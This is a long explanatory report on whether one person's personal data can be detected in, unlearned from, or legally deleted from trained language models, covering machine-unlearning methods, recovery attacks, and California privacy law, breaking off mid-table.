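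Large training datasets make it even harder to detect a single record. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models now train on more data and pass over it fewer times, so each record leaves a weaker trace. Some researchers have responded by testing whole datasets, where thousands of weak signals can add up to a clear one. A broker might use this method to show that a developer had trained on its entire file of a million people. It wouldn't work for Joan, because she has only one record.

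Even a test of a whole dataset needs similar data that the developer definitely did not use, which is hard to find. One well-known benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff, but later researchers found that the dates mentioned in the articles were enough to tell the two groups apart. A method could therefore score well without detecting anything about training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using random strings that already occur in web text, such as hashes. A tester can generate new strings in the same format and compare the model's error on them with its error on the originals.

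A similar comparison might work for Joan's phone number. If a model assigned "0142" a far higher probability than every other ending after her name, the number was very likely in its training data. But the model would need to have memorized the number, and Joan would need access to the probabilities, which commercial chatbots generally don't display. The comparison also wouldn't show where the developer got the number, which could have come from a broker's file, a people-search page or her club's newsletter.

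Searching the training data is much more reliable, when the developer has published it. Infini-gram, a search engine built by researchers at the University of Washington, counts how often a phrase appears in several open corpora. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that match its training data word for word and shows the source documents. Joan would have to type her phone number into someone else's website, but she could learn in seconds whether it was in the data and which page it came from.

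A match would be good evidence that the model had trained on her record, but not quite proof, because the larger Olmo 3 model did not train on quite all of its corpus. A match wouldn't show that the model could reproduce her number. Joan can't run this search for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because only the developers have the corpora.

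## Can one person's data be removed from a trained model?

The only sure way to remove Joan Tarrow's record from a large model is to retrain the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing her details. These methods can work very well when someone simply asks the model for her address, but researchers have recovered much of the supposedly removed information by training such models a little further or by examining their weights. With either approach, the developer also needs to know which text to remove, and deletion requests rarely identify it.

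### Exact and approximate removal

Machine unlearning is any method meant to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for it, which compares the result with a model that never trained on the data. They couldn't require the two models to be identical, because training is partly random. The order of the text varies from run to run, as does the timing of the processors, so two runs on the same corpus end with different weights. They compare probabilities instead. Removal is exact if, for every possible model M:

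P(M, after training with Joan's record and then removing it) = P(M, after training without her record)

An approximate version lets the two probabilities differ slightly. Guo and colleagues proposed one at about the same time, in which the ratio of the two probabilities must stay between e^−ε and e^ε. If ε is 0, removal is exact. If ε is 0.1, any given model is at most about 11% more likely after removal than it would have been without the record.

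Researchers can prove such bounds for simple models, but the calculations are intractable for large language models, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Preference Optimization*. For language models, "approximate" therefore usually means only that the altered model should answer test questions much as a retrained one would, without any proof about its weights.

Even exact removal doesn't guarantee that a model will never output the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a certain phone number could still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

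### Training again without the record

To retrain, a developer deletes Joan's lines from the corpus, resets the weights to random values and trains the model again. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this would take another 56 days and cost roughly $2.75 million. Retraining a leading commercial model would cost far more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million to train.

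The developer could leave out many people's data in a single training run. An Olmo 3 run that left out over 600,000 people, as many as have signed up for DROP, would cost less than $5 per person. But more requests would arrive during the run. A developer held to the 45-day deadline California sets for brokers would always miss it, because training alone takes longer than that.

A cheaper policy is to delete the record from the corpus now and train the next model without it, since developers train new models fairly often anyway. This works only if the next model starts from random weights, but many new versions start from the weights of an old one. In the meantime, people keep using the model that trained on Joan's page.

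Retraining also works only if the developer can find every copy of the record. Bogen and colleagues explain that training examples usually aren't organized by source or by person, and that it is often unclear which data belongs to a person. A family photograph shows several people, only one of whom may have asked for deletion. A search for Joan's phone number would find her main people-search page but miss one that lists her old number, and her brother's page may list her as a relative at 418 Alder Court. If the developer misses a few copies, the new model trains on her address again.

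### Splitting the corpus into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to retrain only part of a system. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, and a developer has to set it up in advance:

1. Divide the corpus at random into, say, 20 shards, so that each document is in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between them.
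3. Within each shard, add the text in slices, and save a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, run all 20 models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

If Joan's page is in the seventh shard, only the seventh model has trained on it. The developer deletes the page, reloads the weights saved just before that model trained on the slice containing it, and retrains the model from there. Removal is exact because the other 19 models never trained on her page. With 50 slices in each shard, removing one record could be up to 510 times faster than retraining everything.

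The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. A random request has a 95% chance of missing any given shard, so the chance that 100 random requests all miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The average number of shards to retrain is therefore:

20 × (1 − 0.95^100) ≈ 19.9

| Random requests, handled together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
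| 100 | 19.9 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than three deletion requests per shard, although slicing still helps a little beyond that.

Removing a record takes more retraining when it has many copies. If ten people-search sites listed Joan and their pages fell into shards at random, her request alone would affect eight of the 20 shards on average. With 50 copies, it would affect 18.5. Since models mostly retain details that appeared many times, removal takes the most retraining for the people who would benefit most from it.

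Using more shards doesn't solve the problem for a language model. To keep 600,000 requests below three per shard, a developer would need more than 200,000 shards. Each shard would then hold fewer than 30 million of Olmo 3's 6 trillion tokens, about as much text as a few hundred novels, and no model trained on so little would be a useful assistant.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on much smaller classification models, using 20 shards. On a dataset of shopping records, handling eight deletion requests was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data recovered most of the lost accuracy, but this leaves any personal data from the earlier training in place.

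A developer that can predict who will ask for deletion can group those people's data so that less of the model needs retraining. For example, it might put all people-search pages in one shard. But a developer that can recognize those pages could instead leave them out of the training data.

SISA also can't help with models that were trained without it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which can't be divided into shards now.

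*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes an exact method that keeps a single model. During training, the developer logs which examples went into each batch, the random numbers used and the size of each step, and regularly saves the weights. To remove a record, the developer goes back to the last weights saved before the record first appeared and replays the rest of training from the log, with a blank in the record's place. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay produced exactly the same weights as a separate run without the deleted data.

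The method saves much computation only for records that first appeared late in training, because the replay has to start before the earliest copy. If a record's *k* copies are scattered at random, the developer must repeat *k*/(*k* + 1) of the training on average, which is half for one copy and 91% for ten. Removing 100 people's records together, with one copy each, means repeating 99%. A developer that didn't keep the required log can't use the method.

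### Changing the weights directly

Most unlearning methods for language models use a little extra training to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, which researchers call the forget set. They also use a sample of other text, the retain set, to preserve the model's general abilities.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse. Suppose a developer wants the model to stop completing "Joan Tarrow lives at 418 Alder" with "Court". The developer gives the model the unfinished address and calculates the error on "Court", as in ordinary training. The developer then works out how each weight affects the error and moves the weights a small step in the direction that increases it. The developer repeats this for every line in the forget set until the model rarely produces any of them.

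But the error has no upper limit. Even after the probability of "Court" has fallen to one in a million, gradient ascent keeps making full-strength changes to weights that the model also uses for other addresses and ordinary sentences. The model's general ability quickly drops toward zero and it produces gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Developers often combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set to slow this down.

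Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), eases off as the text becomes unlikely. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. At the start, *r* is 1. The method adjusts the weights to reduce the following quantity, averaged over the forget set:

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

The developer chooses β, a positive number. As *r* approaches zero, the expression approaches zero, its lower limit, so further changes to the weights reduce it very little. Each step is 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β) times as strong as the same step in gradient ascent. If β is 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as it was, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. With a smaller β, the steps weaken more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

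Model editing is an attempt to find where a model stores a fact and change it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave a model a sentence, such as one about a landmark's location, and scrambled the model's internal signals for the landmark's name so that it no longer produced the right city. They restored the signals one layer at a time to see which layers brought the answer back, then changed the weights in one of those layers so that the model gave a different answer.

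A developer could use editing to replace Joan's street with something harmless. But an edit to "Joan Tarrow lives at" may not change the model's answer to "Who lives at 418 Alder Court?" In 2023, Patil, Hase and Bansal tested editing as a way to delete sensitive facts, and they could still recover the deleted fact 38% of the time.

### Knowing what to remove

All of these methods need more information than a typical deletion request contains.

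| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The full corpus and the location of every copy of the record |
| SISA | The same, plus shards and saved weights from the original training |
| Replay | The same as retraining, plus a log and saved weights from the original training |
| Gradient ascent | The text to forget and, usually, a sample of text to retain |
| NPO | The same as gradient ascent, plus the original model for comparison |
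| Model editing | The person's name, the fact to remove and usually a replacement |

A DROP request contains hashes of names, phone numbers and other identifiers, but no street address. Even if a developer received one and matched the phone number to a page in its corpus, it would learn only what was on that page. The developer needs to know Joan's address to stop the model from producing "418 Alder Court" in other contexts. Joan could provide it herself, but she would then be disclosing her home address to another company to have it suppressed.

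Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, argue that developers will almost never have a complete list of the records to remove, because personal details are scattered through a web-sized corpus and mixed with other text. They therefore tested what happens when a developer knows about only some of the records.

### How well the methods work

Researchers usually compare methods on standard benchmarks. TOFU consists of question-and-answer biographies of 200 invented authors, and the model must forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. MUSE uses news articles and books. According to *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025), it tests whether a model can continue passages it was supposed to forget and answer questions about their content. In RWKU, the model must forget real celebrities. This comes closest to a deletion request, because the developer gets a name but no list of text to forget, and has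 to produce that text, for instance by having the model write about the person. That may work for a celebrity, but a model asked to write about Joan would probably make most of it up.

TOFU's main score for forgetting, called forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains that the test compares the altered model's outputs on the forget set with those of a model that never trained on it. A high value means that the test detected no difference between the outputs, which doesn't show that they are the same. The 1% task covers only two authors and 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

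Zhang and colleagues report that NPO was the first method to get reasonable results on TOFU when forgetting half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. In a newer comparison, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO and two related methods had the best balance of forgetting and general ability when users asked straightforward questions. Methods that only add instructions to the prompt did much worse as the number of authors to forget increased. However, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that results vary strongly with a method's settings, and that the rule for choosing which saved version of the model to test can change the ranking.

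Chen and colleagues ran one of the most informative tests on real personal data. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on news articles and Enron emails, then applied 19 variants of unlearning methods to it. They asked each altered model for people's contact details, trained it a little further and asked again. For comparison, they trained a model without the emails. The table gives the results for methods that had only 20% of the personal records. The last column is a score for answering questions about unrelated news articles.

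| Method | Details recovered by asking | Details recovered after further training | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Training without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Training the model to answer "I don't know" | 16.7% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Gradient ascent and NPO look nearly as effective as leaving out the emails when the model is questioned directly, but only slightly better than doing nothing after further training. Even the model that never had the emails got 13.1% right after further training, presumably because many Enron addresses follow a pattern, so that score is the fairest baseline. Leaving out the emails lowered recovery after further training by 47 percentage points, while gradient ascent lowered it by six.

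RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes text from the forget set, came much closer to the baseline, but the model's score on the news questions fell by more than two-thirds. Its score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell only from 52.6 to 50.5, so a developer who relied on that exam could easily miss the damage.

Gradient ascent worked better when the list covered half of the records instead of a fifth, bringing recovery after further training down to 30.8%. The methods also affected people who weren't on the list almost as much as those who were. Gradient ascent reduced direct recovery to 0.43% for unlisted people and 0.49% for listed ones. This helps a developer that can't find everyone, but it also means that the method mostly made the model worse at giving contact details in general, rather than removing particular people.

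Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether personal details could be recovered from a model after it had been made to forget them. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, trained models to recite these details perfectly, and then tried to make the models forget some of them. One form of gradient ascent appeared to erase the chosen postcodes completely, and the model answered questions about them with nonsense. But with access to the model's token probabilities, the team recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes. The same method did no better than chance on a model that had never trained on those postcodes.

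The 97% comes from only five people's postcodes, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but other details showed a similar pattern. A model trained to decline questions seemed to have forgotten 82% of the birth years, but that fell to 3% once the team looked past the refusals. NPO resisted recovery better, but it also made the model forget less in the first place and still left traces. Settings that made recovery harder tended to damage the model more.

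Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This can also bring back unlearned content, because if unlearning changed the weights only slightly, rounding can undo some of the changes. Earlier work found that rounding brought back general knowledge, but in Hu and colleagues' tests on personal details, rounding alone recovered little.

Both experiments used details that the models had learned in a short, final round of training. Joan's page would instead have been a tiny part of the pretraining data, and it is unclear whether that would make her details easier or harder to remove. If the model had barely memorized them, there might be little to recover.

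Newer methods may also hold up better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents a method that its developers describe as almost irreversible. It reports the best balance on the RWKU benchmark between forgetting and keeping the model useful when removing information about ten people at once. Far more people than that might ask a large developer for deletion.

### When one person's removal exposes another

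Removing some people's data can make other people's data easier to extract. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found this in models trained on images and named it *The Privacy Onion Effect*. When they removed the records most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retrained the models, previously safe records became vulnerable to the same attack, like the next layer of an onion. They warn that unlearning could therefore harm other users' privacy.

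The effect also occurs with personal details in text. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023) describes an experiment in which a GPT-2 model trained on 6,523 email addresses output 44 of them. After it was retrained without those 44, it output 20 others that it had not output before.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, repeated this over several rounds. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia articles, each address once, and fine-tuned a larger version of GPT-2 on the result. They collected every address that appeared in the model's responses to 25,000 prompts, deleted those addresses from the data, and fine-tuned the original model again on what remained. The retrained model then produced other addresses in response to the same prompts. Further addresses stopped appearing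 only after the fourth round of deletions.

Chance could explain some of this, since every training run produces a slightly different model. Borkar and colleagues checked by training five more models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than the models retrained on the same data. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

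Before any deletion, the model already gave the newly exposed addresses higher probabilities than it gave to addresses that never leaked. If two people have similar email addresses, a prompt may produce the one the model memorized more strongly, and deleting that one leaves the other as the most likely answer. This may not fully explain the new leaks, because in the 2023 experiment the model gave the 20 newly leaked addresses higher probabilities after the deletion than before it, so it had apparently memorized them more strongly.

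This means that somebody else's deletion could expose Joan's phone number. Deletion still seems to help people in general. In the 2023 experiment, it reduced the number of leaked addresses from 44 to 20, and Borkar and colleagues eventually got to none. They also found that adding more people's addresses made the existing ones easier to extract in 41 of 45 comparisons, so a smaller collection of personal data is probably safer on the whole.

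In Chen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, making a model forget some people's details also made it less likely to reveal other people's, probably because the method was different. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the listed details and similar ones, whereas retraining leaves out the listed details without lowering the probability of the others. Borkar and colleagues tested only retraining, and only on email addresses in a fine-tuning dataset, so nobody knows how large the effect would be for home addresses in a full pretraining corpus.

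### Checking that a record is gone

If a developer told Joan that it had removed her record, she would have trouble checking. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides them into those that examine a model's behavior and those that examine its weights. Joan can only examine behavior, by asking the chatbot about herself. A single answer without her address is weak evidence that her record is gone, and membership inference barely works on a record that appeared only once in the training data. Chen and colleagues ran a membership inference test before and after unlearning and got scores of 0.436 and 0.424. Both scores are worse than guessing, and the difference between them is too small to show whether unlearning had changed anything.

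*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed that a dishonest company can make a model's answers pass the usual checks without removing the underlying knowledge from the model. In experiments on image classifiers, this deception succeeded about 97% of the time. A company might also do this by mistake, if it blocks the answers and believes that this counts as removal.

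Zhou and colleagues propose checking whether unlearning has taken place by comparing the internal signals of the original and altered models on the deleted data, with other data as a control. Their method was correct in 98.9% of cases when the task was to remove a whole category of images, and in 94.9% when it was to remove individual images. It also rejected over 99% of the fakes. But the auditor needs both versions of the model and the data that was meant to be deleted, so somebody has to keep all three. The researchers did not test the method on a language model.

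As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, training on two different datasets can in principle produce the same weights, so the weights alone can't prove that a record was never used. Convincing evidence has to come from the training process. An auditor could search the new corpus for Joan's phone number, then check from logs that the developer trained the model on that corpus and started from random weights. Such an audit is feasible for retraining but less useful for gradient ascent or NPO, because confirming that a developer ran the procedure doesn't show that it worked.

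### Are approximate methods good enough?

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance. They mainly argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing data from the model and keeping information out of its answers. Suppressing Joan's address in answers doesn't remove whatever the weights contain about her. Removing her page from the training data doesn't stop the model from inferring things about her or repeating what a user pastes in. Neither method controls what people do with the answers, and both can change how the model responds to unrelated questions.

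People who develop approximate methods mostly accept that retraining is ideal but consider it impractical. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), an early paper on these methods, argues that the alternatives also have serious limits. Filtering a corpus before training works only if developers can recognize private information in advance, and what counts as private varies from person to person. Even an imperfect method is therefore useful if it can act on a request after training.

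Approximate methods are easiest to justify when the main danger is a stranger with an ordinary chatbot account. In Chen and colleagues' test, gradient ascent cut the share of direct questions that revealed private data from about one in seven to one in 200, with almost no loss on the news questions. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the stranger can't examine or retrain its weights, so the hidden traces may not matter much. But some companies let customers fine-tune such models, and Chen and colleagues warn that this could be enough to recover private data. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that information a model no longer reveals in one language may still come out in another.

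For this limited purpose, an output filter might do about as well with less risk of damaging the model. Approximate unlearning would have to offer more than a filter does, and there is still little evidence that it reliably removes information from the weights. Approximate unlearning also doesn't resolve the objection of someone who doesn't want the company to use their data at all. Bogen and colleagues accept that imperfect methods may count as reasonable best efforts under some laws, and say policymakers will have to decide how much is enough.

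### Copies that nobody can recall

All of these methods work only on copies of a model that the developer controls, but anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Llama and Olmo 3. If the Allen Institute retrained Olmo 3 without Joan's record, it could replace the file on its own website, but people who had already downloaded the old version could keep using it. They may also have fine-tuned it and published the result under another name.

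Anyone with the weights can also train the model further or examine its token probabilities, which is how Chen's and Hu's teams recovered supposedly unlearned details. Approximate unlearning therefore protects personal data least in the models that are hardest to correct.

Publishing a corrected version of a model can create a new risk. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning made membership inference more effective. Someone with both versions can compare how they respond to a particular record, and a large difference suggests that the record was removed. A stranger who suspected that Joan lived at 418 Alder Court could test the guess this way.

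## Does California's deletion right apply to the model itself?

Nobody has settled whether Californians can make a developer delete their data from a trained model. Since January 2025, the CCPA has recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But lawmakers removed a reference to model weights before passing that wording, and a legislative analysis suggested that a developer could comply by filtering the model's answers. The developer's training data is simpler. From January 1, 2027, a new law will let people make a company delete data it obtained from someone else, which should cover files bought from a broker. But much of what a crawler collects will probably stay exempt as public information.

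### How weights dropped out of AB 1008

The wording about AI systems comes from AB 1008, which began in 2023 as a bill about wild animal permits and was later rewritten to cover the western Joshua tree. In June 2024, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan replaced the bill's text with two changes to the CCPA. CalMatters' *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) reproduces a summary of each version.

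One change was a list of formats in which personal information can exist, including paper documents, text files and "abstract digital formats" such as encrypted files and "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The other narrowed the exemption for publicly available information so that it would no longer cover anything a company gathered from websites by automated mass extraction. Together, the changes would have meant that a crawled page and the weights of a model trained on it could both contain personal information, although the CCPA's deletion right still covered only data collected from the person.

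Industry associations opposed both changes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the July 2 hearing, *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), they argued that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, so companies could not look someone up in them to answer an access or deletion request. They also objected that public information doesn't become private because a program collected it, and that treating it as private would violate the First Amendment. The second objection has some force, because under the June version Joan's address would have been exempt if a clerk copied it from a deed at the county office, but not if a crawler copied the same deed from the county's website.

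Bauer-Kahan replied that generative models can reproduce long passages of their training data, so personal information in that data remains personal information after a model learns it. But she agreed to drop the passage on crawled data and replace the reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2024.

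She also compared language models to .zip files, citing the paper *Language Modeling Is Compression*. A language model can compress a file because it predicts text well. The sender records only how the text differs from the model's predictions, and a recipient with the same model can rebuild the original. The industry groups answered, correctly, that the paper is about using a trained model to compress other files and does not show that a model is a compressed copy of its training data. Memorization is better evidence for her position. If a model can supply Joan's phone number from her name without searching the web, the weights must contain the number in some form.

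The committee presented the new wording as a clarification, made because the opponents had found the old wording confusing. That counts against any argument by a developer that lawmakers considered weights and rejected them. The new wording depends on what a system can do rather than what a file contains, and a model's weights largely determine what it can do. The industry groups evidently thought the bill might still cover weights, because they gave that as one reason when they asked Newsom to veto it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit that advises on privacy policy, also wrote to Newsom that the final language might apply to weights in AI systems.

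The removal of the passage on crawled data is easier to interpret. Lawmakers considered a special rule for crawling and dropped it, so developers can rely on the same public-information exemption as everyone else, but they still have to show that a particular detail qualifies.

### Would a filter be enough?

In April 2024, two months before she rewrote AB 1008, Bauer-Kahan proposed a public register of everyone who trains AI on the personal data of 1,000 or more people or households. *Data Digesters Registration Act* (2024), an analysis of that bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called AI products "black holes in California's information ecosystem" and warned that removing data from a trained model means retraining it from scratch. If lawmakers believed this and still wanted AB 1008 to cover weights fully, they were requiring developers to retrain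 their models whenever someone asked for deletion.

Legislators probably did not intend that. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, describes an analysis written for the Assembly's final vote on August 31. The analysis suggested four ways to comply with a deletion request. A developer could filter the system's inputs and outputs, leave the person's data out of the training data, fine-tune the model not to output the data, or alter the weights directly. Only leaving the data out of training reliably removes it, and only from models that the developer trains afterwards.

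That analysis is some evidence of what lawmakers meant. The voting record in Plural Policy's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) shows that the Assembly first passed AB 1008 in May 2023, when the bill was still about Joshua trees, so the full Assembly first voted on the AI wording on August 31.

But a filter doesn't fit easily with the rest of the CCPA, which requires a company to delete personal information "from its records". CalPrivacy's regulations let a company do this by erasing, deidentifying or aggregating the information, and a filter does none of these. Francis and colleagues add that the company has to keep the person's details to recognize and block them. They think suppressing answers may not be enough if the law treats the model itself as containing personal information. In that case, a company that buys or licenses a model would also have the same obligations as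 one that buys a database of personal records.

The answer depends heavily on the word "systems", which neither AB 1008 nor the CCPA defines. A model is the trained network, while a system can also include the filters, search tools and interface around it. If a company's filter reliably blocks Joan's number, the company could argue that its chatbot as a whole is no longer capable of outputting it, even though the weights haven't changed. That argument would fail for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. Another 2024 law, AB 2885, defines artificial intelligence. The definition, as quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which could describe either the model or the whole product.

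### The privacy agency and its critics

CalPrivacy's staff recommended supporting AB 1008. In a memo to the agency's board, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) reasoned that personal information in an AI system is still personal information, so companies have to respond when people ask to see it, correct it, delete it or stop its sale. Mahoney considered this a restatement of existing law, but some lawyers expected the bill to do more. Mondaq's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations for AI Models* predicted that it would impose additional obligations on models trained on personal data.

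The memo is useful to someone in Joan's position because it rejects the idea that the CCPA stops applying to data once a model has trained on it. But it is a staff recommendation on a pending bill, and it doesn't mention weights or explain how a developer should delete anything from a model. It would be wrong to cite it as a decision on whether the CCPA covers weights.

The industry groups agreed with Mahoney that the format of personal information had never mattered. In their request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), they disputed only whether a model contains personal information, writing that weights "are just numbers". This is a poor argument on its own, because every digital file is just numbers, and an encrypted file looks like random numbers until someone decrypts it.

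They quoted a better argument from a German regulator's paper, which says that training turns text into general patterns with no reference to particular people. The CCPA covers information that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or household. If Joan's page appeared only once in the corpus, the model probably retained nothing that could be linked to her. The argument is much weaker for details that appeared dozens of times, since models can often reproduce those.

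The Future of Privacy Forum took no side on whether models contain personal information. It urged California's regulators to work with technical experts and foreign regulators on an answer. Francis and colleagues expected CalPrivacy or the state's attorney general to settle the question through guidance, rules or enforcement. So far, neither regulator appears to have applied the deletion right to a model's weights, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. When CalPrivacy wrote the DROP regulations, it left the treatment of broker-trained models to future policy.

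### Can the system output Joan's record?

Suppose Joan asks a developer to delete her phone number from its training data and model. The CCPA covers only for-profit companies that do business in California and either have annual revenue above about $25 million or deal in personal data on a large scale. It doesn't cover the Allen Institute, the nonprofit that developed Olmo 3. Joan can search Olmo 3's published training data for her number, but she can't use the CCPA to have it removed.

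If a company is covered, the request about the model depends on whether the system is capable of outputting her number. AB 1008 sets no threshold, so a model that gives the number in one answer out of 1,000 is capable of it in the ordinary sense of the word. But a chatbot can also repeat a number a user has just typed, or produce the right ten digits by luck. A sensible reading would depend on whether the model supplies the number because it learned it, which Joan could test by asking many times with web search turned off.

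If her number never appeared in the model's output, the developer could reply that the model has nothing of hers to delete. That may be wrong, since researchers have trained models a little further and recovered details that seemed to have been lost. It's unclear whether a system is "capable" of outputting something if it would first need more training.

None of this affects her request about the training data. A crawled page or a purchased spreadsheet is an ordinary digital file, and it contains her phone number whether or not the model memorized it.

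### Data that came from someone else

Until the end of 2026, Joan's request would fail for a different reason. The CCPA's deletion right covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. Joan could have the developer delete a number she had typed into its chatbot, but not one it had bought from a broker or copied from a website.

SB 923, the Expanding Privacy Rights Act, removes this limit. Newsom signed it on September 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). It extends the deletion right to information that a business has collected "from or about the consumer" (text reproduced by CalMatters, 2026), which the legislature declares to mean all personal information about the person, regardless of source. The CCPA already defines collecting to include buying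 information or gathering it by any means, so the new right should cover both purchased files and crawled pages.

Its supporters were mainly thinking of companies such as shops that add purchased data to their customer records. Neither CalPrivacy's announcement nor the legislature's findings mention AI training. But the new wording doesn't exempt AI developers, and it seems to clearly cover a developer that bought a broker's file.

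Business groups asked that companies be allowed to stop using data for most purposes instead of deleting it. Under such a rule, an AI developer might have kept Joan's record but left it out of future training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Consumer privacy requests* (2026), an analysis of SB 923, rejected the idea because California's voters had approved separate rights to delete data and to stop its sale.

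The law lets a company keep a record of the request and the minimum data needed to keep the person's information deleted. A developer could therefore keep Joan's phone number on a suppression list and use it to remove her details from later crawls. It might also use the list to block her number in the model's answers, which would partly resolve the problem that a filter has to store what it blocks.

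SB 923 may also make brokers pass deletion requests on to their buyers. The CCPA already requires businesses to pass these requests on to third parties, but that duty has so far been of little use against brokers, because they rarely collect data from the person directly. From January, Joan should be able to send a broker a CCPA request to delete all the non-exempt data it holds about her, and the broker would then have to notify its buyers, including any AI developer.

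DROP won't get these notices sent for her, because it sends requests under the Delete Act, which doesn't require brokers to notify buyers. She would have to write to each broker separately, though she could start with the 32 that told the state they had supplied data to a generative AI developer. She wouldn't need to know who the developers were. However, the section requiring these notices doesn't spell out what a buyer must do after getting one, so the outcome of her request might still depend on the sales contract.

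Another new law, AB 883, requires brokers to check DROP for new requests every 30 days instead of every 45, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It doesn't directly affect developers that aren't brokers.

### Information that counts as public

The exemption for publicly available information is now the main obstacle for someone whose details a crawler collected. Exempt information is not personal information under the CCPA, so the deletion right doesn't cover it in a database, a training corpus or a model. AB 1008 doesn't change this. For example, a homeowner can't make a developer delete her address if it came from the deed to her house.

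Joan's phone number is a harder case. Besides government records, the exemption covers information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public. It also covers information made available by someone the person gave it to, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. If Joan gave her number to a gardening club that printed it in an online newsletter, a developer that crawled the newsletter could probably keep the number.

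If the number came from a warranty card, the developer might still argue that it found the number on a public website and had no reason to think the broker had posted it unlawfully. But Joan didn't publish the number, and it's doubtful that a people-search site counts as widely distributed media. A developer that crawls billions of pages also doesn't form a belief about each one, so it would have to rely on a general assumption that pages open to crawlers are public.

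Someone could even argue that the exemption covers a file that was never on the web. For example, Joan gave her number to the manufacturer without restricting it to a specific audience, and the manufacturer made it available to a broker. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, warns that data could count as public simply because people don't specify an audience each time they share something. A court would probably resist a reading this broad because it would exempt much of the data trade that the CCPA regulates.

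The bill SB 435 would have removed the category for information passed on by others, as well as the test of what a business reasonably believes. CalPrivacy's staff supported it, partly because of the mass scraping of online data. The Assembly committee that analyzed SB 923 said that the two bills together would close significant loopholes. The category SB 435 would delete covers only information that the person had disclosed to someone, so the committee overstated its reach when it claimed that the category lets companies keep any data they scrape. SB 435 didn't pass, and a committee held it on August 13, according to LegiScan's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2026).

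The table applies these rules to the developer's training data, leaving aside the CCPA's other exemptions.

| How the developer got the detail | Can Joan have it deleted in 2026? | From January 1, 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| She typed her phone number into its chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| It bought a marketing file with her number | No | Probably |
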